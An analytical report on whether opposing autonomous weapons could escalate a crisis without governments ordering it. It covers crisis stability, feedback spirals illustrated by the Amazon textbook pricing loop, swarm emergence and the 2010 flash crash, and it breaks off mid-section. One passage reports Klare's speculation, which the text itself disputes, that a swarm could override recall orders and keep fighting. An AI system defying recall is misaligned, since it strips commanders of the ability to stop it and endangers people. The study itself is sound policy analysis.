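# Interacting autonomous weapons: unpredictability, crisis management and recall

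## Autonomous weapons, crises and the argument about them

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades, mostly for shooting down incoming missiles, and the war in Ukraine has led both sides to rely more on onboard software to find and hit targets. Some arms control researchers worry about what happens when two opposing forces both have autonomous weapons. Neither side knows the other's software, so neither can predict how the weapons will react to one another. These researchers argue that, in a political confrontation, the weapons could start a fight that no government had ordered, and that the governments might then be unable to recall them. No publicly documented war has started or widened in this way. The argument rests on theory, analogy with other automated systems, simulations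 and accidents with related weapons, and some of its steps have much better support than others.

### Who selects the target

The definition above follows the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) and depends on whether the operator or the weapon selects the target. A missile that steers itself onto a tank chosen by an operator is only semi-autonomous, however good its guidance. So is a missile that an operator fires at a particular formation of tanks. A weapon sent to find any tank of a given model is autonomous, because the operator chooses the type of target and the weapon chooses the individual tank. The person who activates such a weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where, as the Turkish broadcaster Anews explained in November 2026. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, and some autonomous weapons follow simple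 fixed rules.

Writers on the subject usually sort weapons by what a person can still do after activation. Scharre (2016) sets out the common version in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person to approve each attack, as with a remotely piloted drone whose operator chooses every target. With a human on the loop, the machine keeps attacking unless a supervisor stops it, as with the automatic mode of the Phalanx gun, which warships carry against incoming missiles. With a human out of the loop, nobody can watch the weapon and intervene in time. The usual example is the Israeli Harpy, a drone from the late 1980s that loiters over an area until it detects a radar and then dives onto it. Supervision on the loop can be weaker than it sounds. Scharre points out that the signal may take time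 to arrive and that the supervisor needs time to notice a problem and work out what to do.

Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, objects that the idea of a "human in the loop" looks only at the last moments of an attack. He argues that a human is always in the loop somewhere, because people design the weapon, give it a mission and decide when and where to use it. This seems right about responsibility, but it is less help in a crisis, because whoever set the mission did so before the other side had made its next move. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, raise the more practical difficulty that the same drone may switch between a mode in which a person authorizes the attack and a mode in which software carries it out. The label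 "human in the loop" then describes a particular use of the weapon, and knowing the model is little help in deciding whether it applies.

In Scharre's account, control over an autonomous system has two components, prediction and correction. The operator must be able to predict accurately how the system will behave in its environment, including the conditions under which it will fail, and to take corrective action when it departs from what the operator intended. The unpredictability of interacting weapons is a failure of prediction. Recall, an order that makes a weapon already sent out stop, return or disarm itself, is a form of correction. Up to a point, each component can make up for a lack of the other, so trouble comes when a weapon is both hard to predict and out of reach. A commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will do may still use it safely if she can stop it at once, and a weapon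 beyond anyone's reach may be acceptable if it is simple and the sea around it is empty.

Scharre measures the stakes by "damage potential", the harm a system could do from when it starts to go wrong until someone corrects it. This depends on the system's task, its surroundings and how long correction takes. In the worst case, an autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, and other weapons of the same type, with the same fault, could do this at the same time. He lists civilian deaths, attacks on friendly forces and unintended escalation in a crisis as possible results. He grants that people make such mistakes too, but a person who has to approve each shot has a chance to stop after the first bad one.

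### Crises and escalation

A crisis is a confrontation between states in which war seems possible, time is short and important interests are at stake. Crisis management is how governments try to protect those interests while avoiding war. They move forces, send messages, bargain and hold back. To do this, they need forces that follow orders and enough time to understand each of the other side's moves before responding.

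Crisis stability is the degree to which neither side in a crisis has reason to attack first or is likely to enter a war unintentionally. The idea comes from nuclear strategy. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, quote a 1985 definition by the US Office of Technology Assessment, which called weapons destabilizing if they added significant incentives to attack in a crisis, particularly before leaders had time to collect reliable information and weigh their options. The standard Cold War example was the missile that carried several warheads. One such missile could destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, so the side that fired first had an advantage. A side that feared being hit first felt pressure to launch on a warning alone, in the ten to thirty minutes before the warheads arrived. Altmann and Sauer apply the same test to conventional forces,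 where the treaty on conventional armed forces in Europe already aimed to remove the capability for surprise attack.

Escalation means moving from peace to war, or to a higher level of violence. It can be deliberate, inadvertent or accidental. In an invented example, two states, Averna and Brell, both claim a strait and patrol it with armed, uncrewed boats.

Averna's president orders the boats to sink a Brellian patrol craft. This is deliberate escalation, because she knows that Brell will see it as a step up and wants it to.

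Suppose instead that she orders the boats five miles closer to Brell's coast to shield a tanker. Brell's general staff decided long ago, but never announced, that it would treat armed craft inside a certain line as the start of a landing. The boats cross that line, and Brell opens fire. This is inadvertent escalation, because she moved the boats deliberately but did not know they would cross Brell's line.

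In the last version, nobody in Averna gives an order. A Brellian patrol craft turns sharply to avoid a fishing net, the software on an Avernan boat classifies the turn as the start of an attack, and the boat sinks the craft. Ministers in Brell may find it very hard to tell this accidental escalation from the president's deliberate order, because they have lost a patrol craft in both cases.

### Five premises

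The argument that autonomous weapons could take a crisis out of the hands of the governments in it has five premises:

1. Opposing autonomous weapons will operate near each other in a crisis.
2. Nobody can know beforehand what they will do together.
3. An unintended clash between them can grow before people stop it.
4. Governments will answer the clash as if the other side had intended it, or will strike first for fear of it.
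5. Nobody can reliably call the weapons back, least of all after losing command of them.

The conclusion is that leaders lose what they need to settle the crisis, which is control over their own forces and time to talk.

An accidental war requires an actual clash, which must spread and be misread by governments. The second half of premise 4 requires less. A government that merely believes it might lose control of events, or lose its forces to a faster opponent, has a reason to strike early even if no machine ever misfires. This is the old problem of crisis stability. If both governments could halt their weapons within a minute or so, an accidental clash might still end with apologies, but premise 5 rules out that remedy.

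Altmann and Sauer accept the general conclusion. They expect autonomous weapons to spread easily, feed an arms race and make both crisis instability and escalation more likely. They also report an opposing argument, made mainly about the laws of war but relevant to crises, that a machine feels no fear and has no instinct to preserve itself, so its designers can have it hold its fire where a frightened sailor would shoot. Averna could program its boats to accept being rammed, but a navy with expensive boats and a rival it distrusts might not choose that setting.

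### Will the weapons meet?

Present deployments can test Premise 1 more fully than the other premises, and some of the evidence is old. In April 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) listed the Phalanx gun, the US Navy's Aegis combat system, the Patriot air-defence missile and drones of the Harpy type as weapons that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a person pulling the trigger for each shot. Altmann and Sauer would call most of these automatic and keep the word autonomous for something more capable. The defensive systems sit on ships, on trailers or at fixed sites, fire at objects such as missiles and mortar shells, and repeat pre-programmed actions within tight limits. Altmann and Sauer admit there is a large grey area, however, which includes systems that automatically target the source of incoming fire. In a crisis, a weapon's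 location matters more than its label. Warships with automatic defences already sail near rival forces, but whether their crews have switched the automatic mode on remains an open question.

Much of the autonomy in the newer weapons is a response to jamming. A remotely piloted drone commonly depends on satellite navigation and on a radio link that carries video to the operator and commands back. An enemy who jams these signals with noise leaves the drone unable to tell where it is or cut off from its operator. Onboard software can do much of the navigating and piloting without outside signals, by matching the camera's picture against stored maps to find the way and against stored images to find a target. *Without GPS and constant communication*, a September 2026 report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, describes electronic warfare as one of the main drivers of autonomous systems for this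 reason. ARI thinks the loss of communications is the strongest military case for autonomy, since the alternative is a weapon that goes inert, but adds that people also cannot recall a weapon once communications are cut.

Speed is another motive for autonomy. Dropping the communication link removes the delay between an operator's command and the weapon's response, and Altmann and Sauer expect this to give a clear advantage over an opponent who still controls weapons remotely. They cite Bob Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, who said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority only for things faster than human reaction, such as cyber or electronic warfare. He conceded that a competitor might be more willing to delegate, and that the United States would then have to decide how to compete. If rivals reason this way about each other, both sides in a confrontation are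 likely to have autonomous weapons.

The most common result so far in Ukraine's own forces is a modest function called target lock, which many Ukrainian drones have. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now works as an analyst for an unmanned systems regiment, described it to Business Insider in August 2026. According to HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, which relayed the interview, the operator finds a target on the video and marks it, and the software then tracks it through the last seconds of flight even if the link fails. Links often fail at that point, for reasons that include Russian jamming and steep dives, which can turn the antenna of a drone that communicates by Starlink away from the satellites. A drone with target lock is semi-autonomous by the American definition because a person has chosen the target.

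Other Ukrainian uses come closer to letting software select the target. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones by truck close to Russian air bases and, by its own count, hit 41 aircraft. Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал* repeats the Ukrainian account that some drones lost their signal, continued on a planned route with the help of AI, and armed their warheads automatically when they detected their targets. The planners could be said to have selected a specific group of parked aircraft, or only a type of aircraft, leaving the rest to the software. Ukraine's defence ministry also claims a tenfold rise in AI-guided strikes during 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. The ministry has run large trials in which a drone had to fly two kilometres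 and then detect and acquire a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away. However, "AI-guided" strikes may include some in which a person chose the target, and the tenfold rise may have started from a small number.

The evidence for weapons that choose their own targets is stronger on the Russian side, though most of it reaches the public through Ukrainian officials. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president on defence technology, said on 2 December 2026 that Kyiv had two electronic "domes" against the Shahed, the long-range attack drone that Russia builds as the Geran. One jams satellite navigation and the other jams radio control. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* quotes him as saying that drones relying on autonomous guidance were therefore hitting the city "practically 'at random'".

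His statement shows how jamming can push an attacker from one method of control to the next. An attacker whose link is jammed can also build a better one instead of turning straight to autonomy. Moroziuk (2026), in *'Very difficult to defeat'*, reported in October that Russia had fitted its long-range drones with cameras and mesh networks, in which drones relay signals for one another, for precise strikes on Kyiv. If the defender jams that radio link too, on-board targeting is one of the few ways left to hit a specific target.

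Reports of the same statement differ on whether jammed Russian drones search for and select targets, which would make them autonomous weapons, or lose their way and come down on whatever lies beneath, which would make them stray munitions. NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) reports that the drones select targets with on-board systems, while Stanovych's (2026) headline is *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen to be*. Adevărul's *Dronele „Shahed” se transformă în rachete* suggests that both occur. It reports Beskrestnov's explanation that some jammed drones go on looking for an objective as long as they have fuel, while others run a different program and may strike without precisely identifying anything.

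Some sources outside the Ukrainian government also report that Russian drones can act autonomously. Rob Lee, of the Foreign Policy Research Institute in the United States, wrote in December that some of Russia's AI-equipped drones are fully autonomous and others combine remote and automated control, according to OBOZ.UA's *Росія все частіше застосовує проти України ударні дрони з ШІ*. He added that the recognition software often produces false positives. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, dates the Russian work to 2023 and likewise reports that some designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, makes the most specific claim, that on 6 July a drone with no connection to its operator chose its own targets in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. This claim is among the hardest to assess, because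 the article is an opinion piece and confirming how one drone chose its targets would require evidence such as recovered software or flight data.

Swarms and interceptors would matter more for premise 1 than any of these, because their makers build them to react to other machines, but the public record on them is thinner. Altmann and Sauer recount that in October 2016 the Pentagon showed a swarm of 103 small Perdix drones that made collective decisions and adjusted their formation in flight. In a survey of public information from 2019 to 2024, Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Hivemind, American software that can coordinate swarms among other uses, as deployed, and a Chinese aircraft that carries a swarm of drones as only demonstrated. Among anti-drone weapons, they list the Abzats, a Russian vehicle, as deployed and LOCUST, an American laser, as demonstrated. Such a listing shows that a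 system exists and has some AI or unmanned function, but not that anyone lets it fire without approval.

Both sides in one war now use weapons with on-board targeting, and at least one of them probably uses autonomous weapons in the strict sense. This still falls short of premise 1. The drones over Kyiv attack buildings and vehicles, and nothing in these reports shows them reacting to Ukrainian autonomous weapons. Ukraine is also already at war. In a crisis before any shooting, heavy jamming might not have started, most links would work, and a cautious government would have less reason to let its weapons act without operators. However, a navy or air force that has bought weapons for a war with jamming will bring the same weapons to the crisis, with the autonomous mode already installed. Deveraux expects such weapons to proliferate on the battlefield within a few years, and UNN's *An expert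 explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026) reports that Lee expects Russia to build AI into more of its drones and cheap cruise missiles in 2027. On this evidence, premise 1 is a reasonable forecast for well-armed rivals, but nobody has yet observed it in a crisis.

How much people still do in individual attacks is largely unknown, and Anews notes that public information does not always establish it. Film of an impact seldom shows whether an operator or a program picked the target. The people who know belong to armies at war, and Ukrainian spokesmen have an interest in describing their own drones as under human control and Russia's as indiscriminate. Even Ukrainian specialists differ in emphasis. One expert whom UNN interviewed in September thought that operators would remain necessary in the medium term, while another spoke of AI selecting and recognizing targets in practically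 every long-range strike that Ukrainian units publicized. A government facing a rival's drones in a crisis would have better intelligence, but it would still be trying to learn a software setting that the rival could change between sorties.

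## Why interacting autonomous weapons are hard to predict

According to premise 2, nobody can know in advance how opposing autonomous weapons will interact. A weapon is unpredictable in this sense when its operator's predictions of what it will do in the conditions it meets are not accurate enough to act on. Better weapons are not necessarily more predictable, since some bad weapons are easy to predict and two excellent ones may together produce a result that neither owner foresaw.

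### Reliable weapons with unpredictable results

A weapon is unreliable if it often fails to work as designed. In the invented dispute over the strait, for example, one in twenty of Averna's torpedoes might fail to explode. But the navy knows that rate and can fire two at a time.

A weapon's behavior is random when it depends on chance. Averna might program its boats to choose their patrol routes at random, so that Brell cannot lie in wait for them. The boats could do this with perfect reliability, and Averna would know the odds of each route but not which one a boat would take on a given night.

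A single weapon can also be unpredictable even when it has no fault and nothing in it is random. As Scharre points out, autonomous systems do exactly what they were programmed to do, which makes them reliable but also "brittle", because they cannot depart from their instructions when the situation changes. His example is an alarm clock set to p.m. by mistake. The Avernan boat that wrongly classified a swerve around a fishing net as an attack would make the same error every time. Engineers may find the error easy to explain afterwards. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), treats predictability and understandability as separate qualities. A system is predictable if it does what people expect, and understandable if people can follow the reasons for what it does.

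Suppose Averna solves all of these problems. Its boats never break down or act by chance, and its engineers know exactly how the boats will respond to any movement by another vessel. The engineers still cannot say what will happen in the strait, because their boat is responding to a Brellian boat that is responding to it. To predict their own boat's tenth move, they need to know the Brellian boat's first nine, and for that they need Brell's software.

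This unpredictability comes from the interaction, and better engineering on one side does not remove it, because a more reliable boat would only carry out its half of the exchange more dependably. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) adopts an American military definition of failure as a loss of intended function or an inability to perform as designed. Its examples of possible causes include "inadvertent interactions", which it labels "flash war". A flash war, named after stock-market flash crashes such as the one in 2010, is a conflict that machines start or widen faster than people can intervene. The definition of failure fits this example awkwardly, because both boats may perform exactly as their designers intended and still produce a battle.

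### A model of the exchange

A small model shows how this can happen. A gust of wind pushes Averna's boat (A) or Brell's boat (B) slightly towards the other. B responds to each of A's moves with a move *b* times as large, and A responds to each of B's moves with a move *a* times as large. A round consists of one response from each boat, so each round multiplies the disturbance by *ab*, and after *n* rounds the disturbance is (*ab*)ⁿ times its original size. It grows if *ab* is more than 1 and dies out if *ab* is less than 1.

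Suppose that *a* is 1.2, so that A responds to every move with one that is 20 per cent larger. What happens next depends on *b*:

| Brell's multiplier (*b*) | Growth per round (*ab*) | Size after 20 rounds (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| 0.85 | 1.02 | 1.5 |
| 1.0 | 1.20 | 38 |
| 1.1 | 1.32 | 258 |

If each round takes half a second, all of this happens in ten seconds. Nothing in the model is random and neither boat malfunctions, so anyone who knew both multipliers could calculate the result on paper. Averna knows only its own. Its analysts might estimate that *b* is between 0.8 and 1.1, which would be good for a rival's secret software, but their highest and lowest forecasts for ten seconds ahead would still differ by a factor of almost 600. Brell has the same difficulty with *a*. Brell's multiplier of 1.1 would be harmless against an opponent whose multiplier was 0.8,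 because the product would be only 0.88.

Real boats have a top speed and a limited number of moves, so the growth would soon stop, but a boat with permission to fire might reach its firing threshold first. If the threshold is a hundred times the original disturbance, boats with multipliers of 1.2 and 1.1 cross it in the 17th round, after eight and a half seconds. If the gust had been half as strong, they would have crossed it in the 20th round, a second and a half later. Calmer weather or steadier steering would therefore delay the crossing only slightly.

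Weather forecasting has the same general problem. The Princeton course reading *Limits to prediction* explains that in some systems, arbitrarily small differences at the start tend to grow over time. Any limit on how precisely people can measure the starting conditions therefore limits the accuracy of a forecast, more severely the further ahead they look.

The crew of a nearby ship might not notice that a spiral was under way. According to UNIDIR, hidden interactions in a complex system can create feedback loops that operators can only infer, and operators may not know that a loop exists if it falls outside their mental picture of how the system works. The Avernan and Brellian supervisors would each see their own boat respond correctly to the other side's increasingly aggressive boat.

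### The $23.7 million textbook

In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon unintentionally ran almost exactly this loop. Michael Eisen, a biologist, came across it when a member of his laboratory tried to buy Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook from 1992. Fifteen used copies were on sale from $35.54, but the two new copies started at $1,730,045.91.

In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) worked out the sellers' pricing rules by following their listings. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. The product of the two multipliers is about 1.268, so the price rose by roughly 27 per cent a day. When Eisen's laboratory first looked, bordeebook's copy cost about $2.2 million. Ten rounds later, on 18 April, it cost $23,698,655.93.

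Either rule would have been sensible against a competitor with a fixed price. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. Bordeebook's rule is odder, because a seller who is always more expensive should expect few sales. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book. It had a long record of good customer ratings and may have hoped that some buyers would pay extra for them. If somebody ordered, it would have to buy a copy elsewhere, so it needed to charge well above the going price. Against a rival who always asked $100, profnath would have stayed at $99.83 and bordeebook at about $127. As Eisen observed, the spiral required only two sellers responding to each other with multipliers whose product exceeded 1.

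Profnath's multiplier was below 1, so it always set its price below its competitor's, but the price still rose. Similarly, programming Averna's boats to respond to every move with a slightly smaller one would not prevent escalation in the strait if Brell's boats respond with much larger ones.

The spiral ended on 19 April, when profnath's price fell to $106.23 and bordeebook's rule promptly produced $134.97. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) credits profnath with spotting the problem. If the price had started near that level, the two rules would have taken about seven weeks to reach the peak, and nobody at either firm seems to have looked at the listing in that time. Altmann and Sauer, who use the case as an analogy for weapons, note that it did no damage because nobody bought the book. The case is good evidence that two simple, reliable programs can produce a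 result that neither owner wants, but it is limited as evidence about weapons. The sellers had set no upper limit on their prices, a safeguard that a weapon designer would be more likely to think of, and a mispriced book can stay on a website for a month without hurting anyone.

### What each side cannot find out

Eisen could read both prices on a public page, and he worked out the two pricing rules to several decimal places within days. A navy would find it much harder to work out the rules that a rival's boats follow.

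Rivals hide their software from each other. Altmann and Sauer think no state would let others inspect the programs that run its weapons, and an inspection would prove little because the owner could change the software back within minutes. Cummings (2026) notes in a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy that armed forces are also unwilling to share information about performance problems. Brell's engineers may therefore have known for years about a fault that Averna will discover only in the strait. Averna can estimate *b* by watching Brell's boats on patrol, but it learns only how they respond, in whatever mode Brell uses in peacetime, to what Avernan boats have already done. Navies already reserve some radar settings for war so that nobody can record them beforehand, and they could do the same with an autonomous boat's combat mode.

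In war, both sides usually want to be unpredictable, which makes their hidden software a bigger problem. Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy secretary of defense, promised that the large numbers of autonomous systems the Pentagon planned to buy would be "harder to plan for, harder to hit, harder to beat" (quoted in Klare, *Will AI Weapons of War Start Communicating with Each Other?*). In *Swarm Robotics*, a report for UNIDIR, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) foresee deception as one military use for groups of cooperating robots, which could act as decoys, make false manoeuvres or imitate a single large vehicle. They mention that Israeli forces have already used similar decoys in Syria, where radars mistook drones for attacking aircraft.

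Predictability also has a military disadvantage. Scharre lists enemy manipulation of a weapon's behaviour among the things that could turn autonomous weapons against their own side, and an enemy can only manipulate behaviour that it can anticipate. In a milder case, once Eisen and his friends could predict the sellers' prices to the fifth significant digit, they began to think of ways to exploit them. In a crisis, a government has good reason to show the other side that its forces will hold back, but it would have to do so with weapons whose designers tried to make them hard to predict.

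Altmann and Sauer argue that neither testing nor training can cover interactions between opposing autonomous weapons in advance, and that no one can work out all the possible outcomes. Averna can build mock Brellian boats, but it must write their software itself, so it tests its weapons against its own guess at how the real boats behave. It can also test its boats against one another. With a multiplier of 0.9 each, they would pass easily, because the product of the two multipliers is 0.81 and every disturbance would die out. Against Brellian boats with a multiplier of 1.2, the product would be 1.08 and a disturbance would grow, which Averna would not have learned from its tests.

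Even when the weapons' software is fully known, the number of possible situations grows very fast with the number of units. Two boats form one pair, twenty form 190, and the 103 drones of the Perdix swarm form 5,253. Counting pairs understates the problem, because the state of the whole group matters. If each of twenty boats can be in only ten states, such as turning left or low on fuel, the group can be in 10²⁰ states, and a computer checking a million of them every second would need about three million years to check them all. Scharre concludes that the more complex a system becomes, the harder it is for its makers to verify its behaviour under all conditions, because there are too many possible interactions within the system and with its surroundings.

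Machine learning adds another difficulty. An engineer can read the instructions in a program with fixed rules, but a neural network learns patterns from large numbers of examples and will produce an answer for any input, even one unlike anything in those examples. A clash between two new weapons is likely to produce such inputs, since nobody has data from one. When UNIDIR released a later report by Holland Michel on data and autonomous systems, it warned that the harsh and changing nature of conflict makes suitable data hard to collect, and that such systems cannot always be expected to perform in the field as they did in tests. Holland Michel called their ways of failing "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". UNIDIR repeated the concern in a 2025 submission to the United Nations, saying that problems with the quality, availability and biases of data may lead to unpredictable and harmful outcomes.

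This last difficulty applies to fewer weapons than public discussion of AI might suggest. Cummings reports that the vast majority of AI in weapons is still the older, rule-based kind, although armed forces are making significant efforts to add neural networks. Learning would make the interaction problem worse, but the problem can arise without it, as it did with the two booksellers, who used nothing more advanced than multiplication.

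### Emergent behaviour inside a swarm

So far each side has had one boat, or several that act separately. A swarm is a group of robots that coordinate with one another to carry out a shared task. A person may tell the swarm to search an area, but does not steer each member. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe several ways the robots then divide the work. One robot may lead while the others follow. In other designs, the robots exchange messages and converge on a plan by something like a vote or an auction.

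Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that no member was individually programmed to show. An ant is nearly blind and follows fairly simple rules, yet a colony can hunt and move large prey. Similarly, a designer might program every drone to keep ten metres from its neighbours and match their average direction. The drones will form a flock, although the program contains no instruction to form one. Designers value emergent behaviour because it may let a group solve problems that the designers could not have solved by writing out every step. But the behaviour may also be unwanted, such as when two halves of a swarm circle each other because each half is matching the other's direction.

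Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method for working out how a group will behave from the rules its members follow. Experts disagree about how much this matters. Some participants in UN talks have said that swarms are inherently unpredictable. Other specialists think people can predict certain simple group behaviours, even if the details are harder to predict, and some believe that careful design and modelling can keep a swarm under control. People are good at spotting patterns in groups, which may help an operator recognize what a swarm is doing. But the operator sees only the data the robots send back, and weak communications or noisy sensors can hide the pattern.

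An enemy can also, in effect, interfere with the rules by jamming the messages between robots. The drones in the example would then lose track of some of their neighbours and match the direction of the few they could still detect. Their owner might know little about how the swarm behaves when drones lose contact with each other, even after studying the intact swarm for years.

Klare is more pessimistic about emergence. He warns that a swarm might jointly adopt tactics that nobody had programmed, possibly including escalatory acts such as destroying communications facilities that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. This is possible in principle. A swarm ordered to destroy radars in an area might, through many small choices by its members, reach that goal in a way its commanders would have forbidden had they thought of it. Klare also asks whether a "group-mind" could override its instructions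 to return to base and continue the war on its own, and he compares this to the *Terminator* films. He offers no evidence for that, and emergence in the technical sense does not require disobedience, since drones can form a flock while following their instructions.

Klare's stronger evidence is a quotation from the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which favoured the rapid military use of AI. In 2021 it warned that conflicts might escalate unintentionally because of "untested complexities of interaction between AI-enabled and autonomous weapon systems". Klare reads this as a reference to emergent behaviour, but the warning fits a clash between opposing weapons at least as well, and the difference matters in crises.

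The owner of a swarm has written the rules for all its members, and they all serve the same purpose. She can fly them together, watch what emerges and change the rules if she dislikes it. When two hostile swarms meet, nobody has both sets of rules or can test them together, and each designer has tried to exploit the other side's weaknesses. In the two-boat model, emergence can leave Averna unsure of its own multiplier, while the clash also involves Brell's. Averna might remove the uncertainty about its own multiplier through years of careful work, but it would still face the uncertainty from the clash.

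Opposing swarms do not seem to have fought each other yet, and the technology has developed more slowly than the writing about it. In 2020, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli described military swarms as brittle and not yet operational, although several countries were already studying how to use one swarm against another. Five years later, *Towards applied swarm robotics* still found that research relied mostly on simulations or on small robots with limited sensors and computing power, and that swarms had no widespread commercial or industrial use. Armed forces may be ahead of the published research, but if they are not, much of what is known about swarms comes from conditions far less demanding than battle.

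### Are people any easier to predict?

One may object that commanders have never been able to predict their opponents. A nervous gunner or an ambitious captain can also start a fight unexpectedly. In some respects a machine should be easier to predict, at least for its owner, who can run the same program a thousand times without fatigue or anger affecting the results.

The comparison is fair, but people have two advantages in a crisis. First, they can doubt what they see. During the Cold War and afterwards, American and Soviet warning systems several times falsely indicated a nuclear attack. Altmann and Sauer mention sunlight reflected from clouds and training tapes accidentally fed into the system. In each case people double-checked and held back. These cases come from a world in which no nuclear war happened, so they cannot show how often such restraint would fail. They do show that people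 can recognize that something is wrong in situations that no procedure had covered, which brittle software cannot do.

People also act more slowly than the boats in the model. Two captains who misread each other may exchange one or two moves in ten seconds, while the boats exchange twenty. With multipliers of 1.2 and 1.1, a disturbance grows to only 1.7 times its original size in two rounds. The captains may be just as unpredictable as the boats, but they have more time to find out what is happening before the error becomes large.

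### Can statistics or simulation help?

Physicists can predict the pressure of gas in a tank very accurately, even though they cannot follow a single molecule. The behaviour of many weapons may be predictable in the same way, even if no one can say what each weapon will do. The specialists who think that some group behaviours are predictable have something like this in mind. This approach may well work for questions about averages, such as how long a swarm needs to search a bay.

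A low average rate of accidents is less reassuring in a crisis, because a single shot can change its course. Suppose that one encounter in a thousand between Avernan and Brellian boats ends in an unintended shot. If the boats meet fifty times a day for a month, and the encounters are independent, the chance of at least one such shot is about 78 per cent. Knowing that figure might persuade both governments to keep the boats in port. But they could learn it only from a long series of similar encounters, and in a crisis conditions change and crews switch their weapons to modes they have not used before.

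Simulation lets a team run millions of encounters without danger. A program can also search for failures by adjusting the weather, distances and timing until something goes wrong, which finds faults that ordinary tests miss. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. If 3,000 random trials produce no failures, a team can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand, but only if the simulated encounters resemble the real ones, including the behaviour of Brell's boats.

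Another approach is to check every case mathematically. If the twenty boats in the earlier example are identical and it does not matter which one is doing what, engineers can reduce the group's 10²⁰ states to about ten million, which a computer could check in seconds. But ten states are far too few to describe a boat. With a thousand per boat, which is still a crude description of its position, speed, fuel and ammunition, the same shortcut leaves more than 10⁴¹ states for the group. The proof also applies only to the engineers' model of the sea and the enemy, so it does not cover fishing nets, for example, if the engineers left them out.

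Simulation is better at showing which opponents would be dangerous. Averna can run its boats against many invented versions of Brell's, with multipliers from 0.5 to 1.5, and will find that its multiplier of 1.2 leads to growth whenever Brell's is above about 0.83. Averna still will not know Brell's actual multiplier, but it will know that 1.2 is a bad choice unless it is sure that Brell's is below that level, and it can choose a lower number.

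### Setting limits instead of making forecasts

That suggests a different answer to premise 2, which is to limit what the weapons can do instead of trying to predict the details. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that people do not always need to anticipate the full behaviour of a system of interacting AIs. The US Air Force reached a practical version of this idea with the Perdix drones. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli recount that planners at first wanted a flight plan for each drone, as they would for any aircraft. The drones chose their own paths in flight, so no such plans could exist, and the planners learned to ask instead for "a box", a block of airspace that the swarm would stay inside.

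For many purposes, it is enough to know the limits on what the boats can do. Averna's admiral does not need to know where each boat will be at noon if she knows that all of them will be west of a certain line and that none carries more than four rounds. She can also limit how strongly her boats respond. If she is confident that Brell's multiplier is no higher than 1.5, any multiplier below 0.66 for her own boats will make every disturbance die out. Requiring a person to approve before any boat fires would be safer still, but the boats would then be semi-autonomous and the argument would no longer cover them.

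A navy might not set these limits because they have drawbacks. Boats that respond to every move with a much smaller one will give way whenever Brell pushes, and Brell will notice. The limits also depend on guesses about the other side. If Brell's real multiplier is 2, Averna's 0.65 is too high. A box in the western half of the strait does not keep Brell's boats out of it.

Premise 2 is therefore too strong if it means a government can know nothing about an encounter beforehand. Averna can know the worst its own boats can do, provided it has built the limits well and the software stays within them under fire. But it cannot know how close Brell's boats will push its own boats to those limits, or whether Brell has set any limits at all.

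## What automated systems have done when they interacted

According to premises 2 and 3, opposing weapons will interact in ways nobody foresaw, and a clash between them can grow before people stop it. Stock exchanges and air-defence units have already had accidents with fast automated systems, and investigators have timed some of these accidents to the second. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre used the example of stock trading, which moves too fast for people to step in, to ask whether a flash war was possible.

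### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The staffs of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Traders were already nervous about Greek government debt that day, and by 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones share index had fallen by about 2.5 per cent. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The fund wanted protection in case the shares it owned lost value.

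The fund used a program that was set to sell at a target rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went. If 10,000 contracts had changed hands in that minute, the target was 900, and if 100,000 had, it was 9,000. This rule is reasonable as long as heavy trading means that there are many willing buyers.

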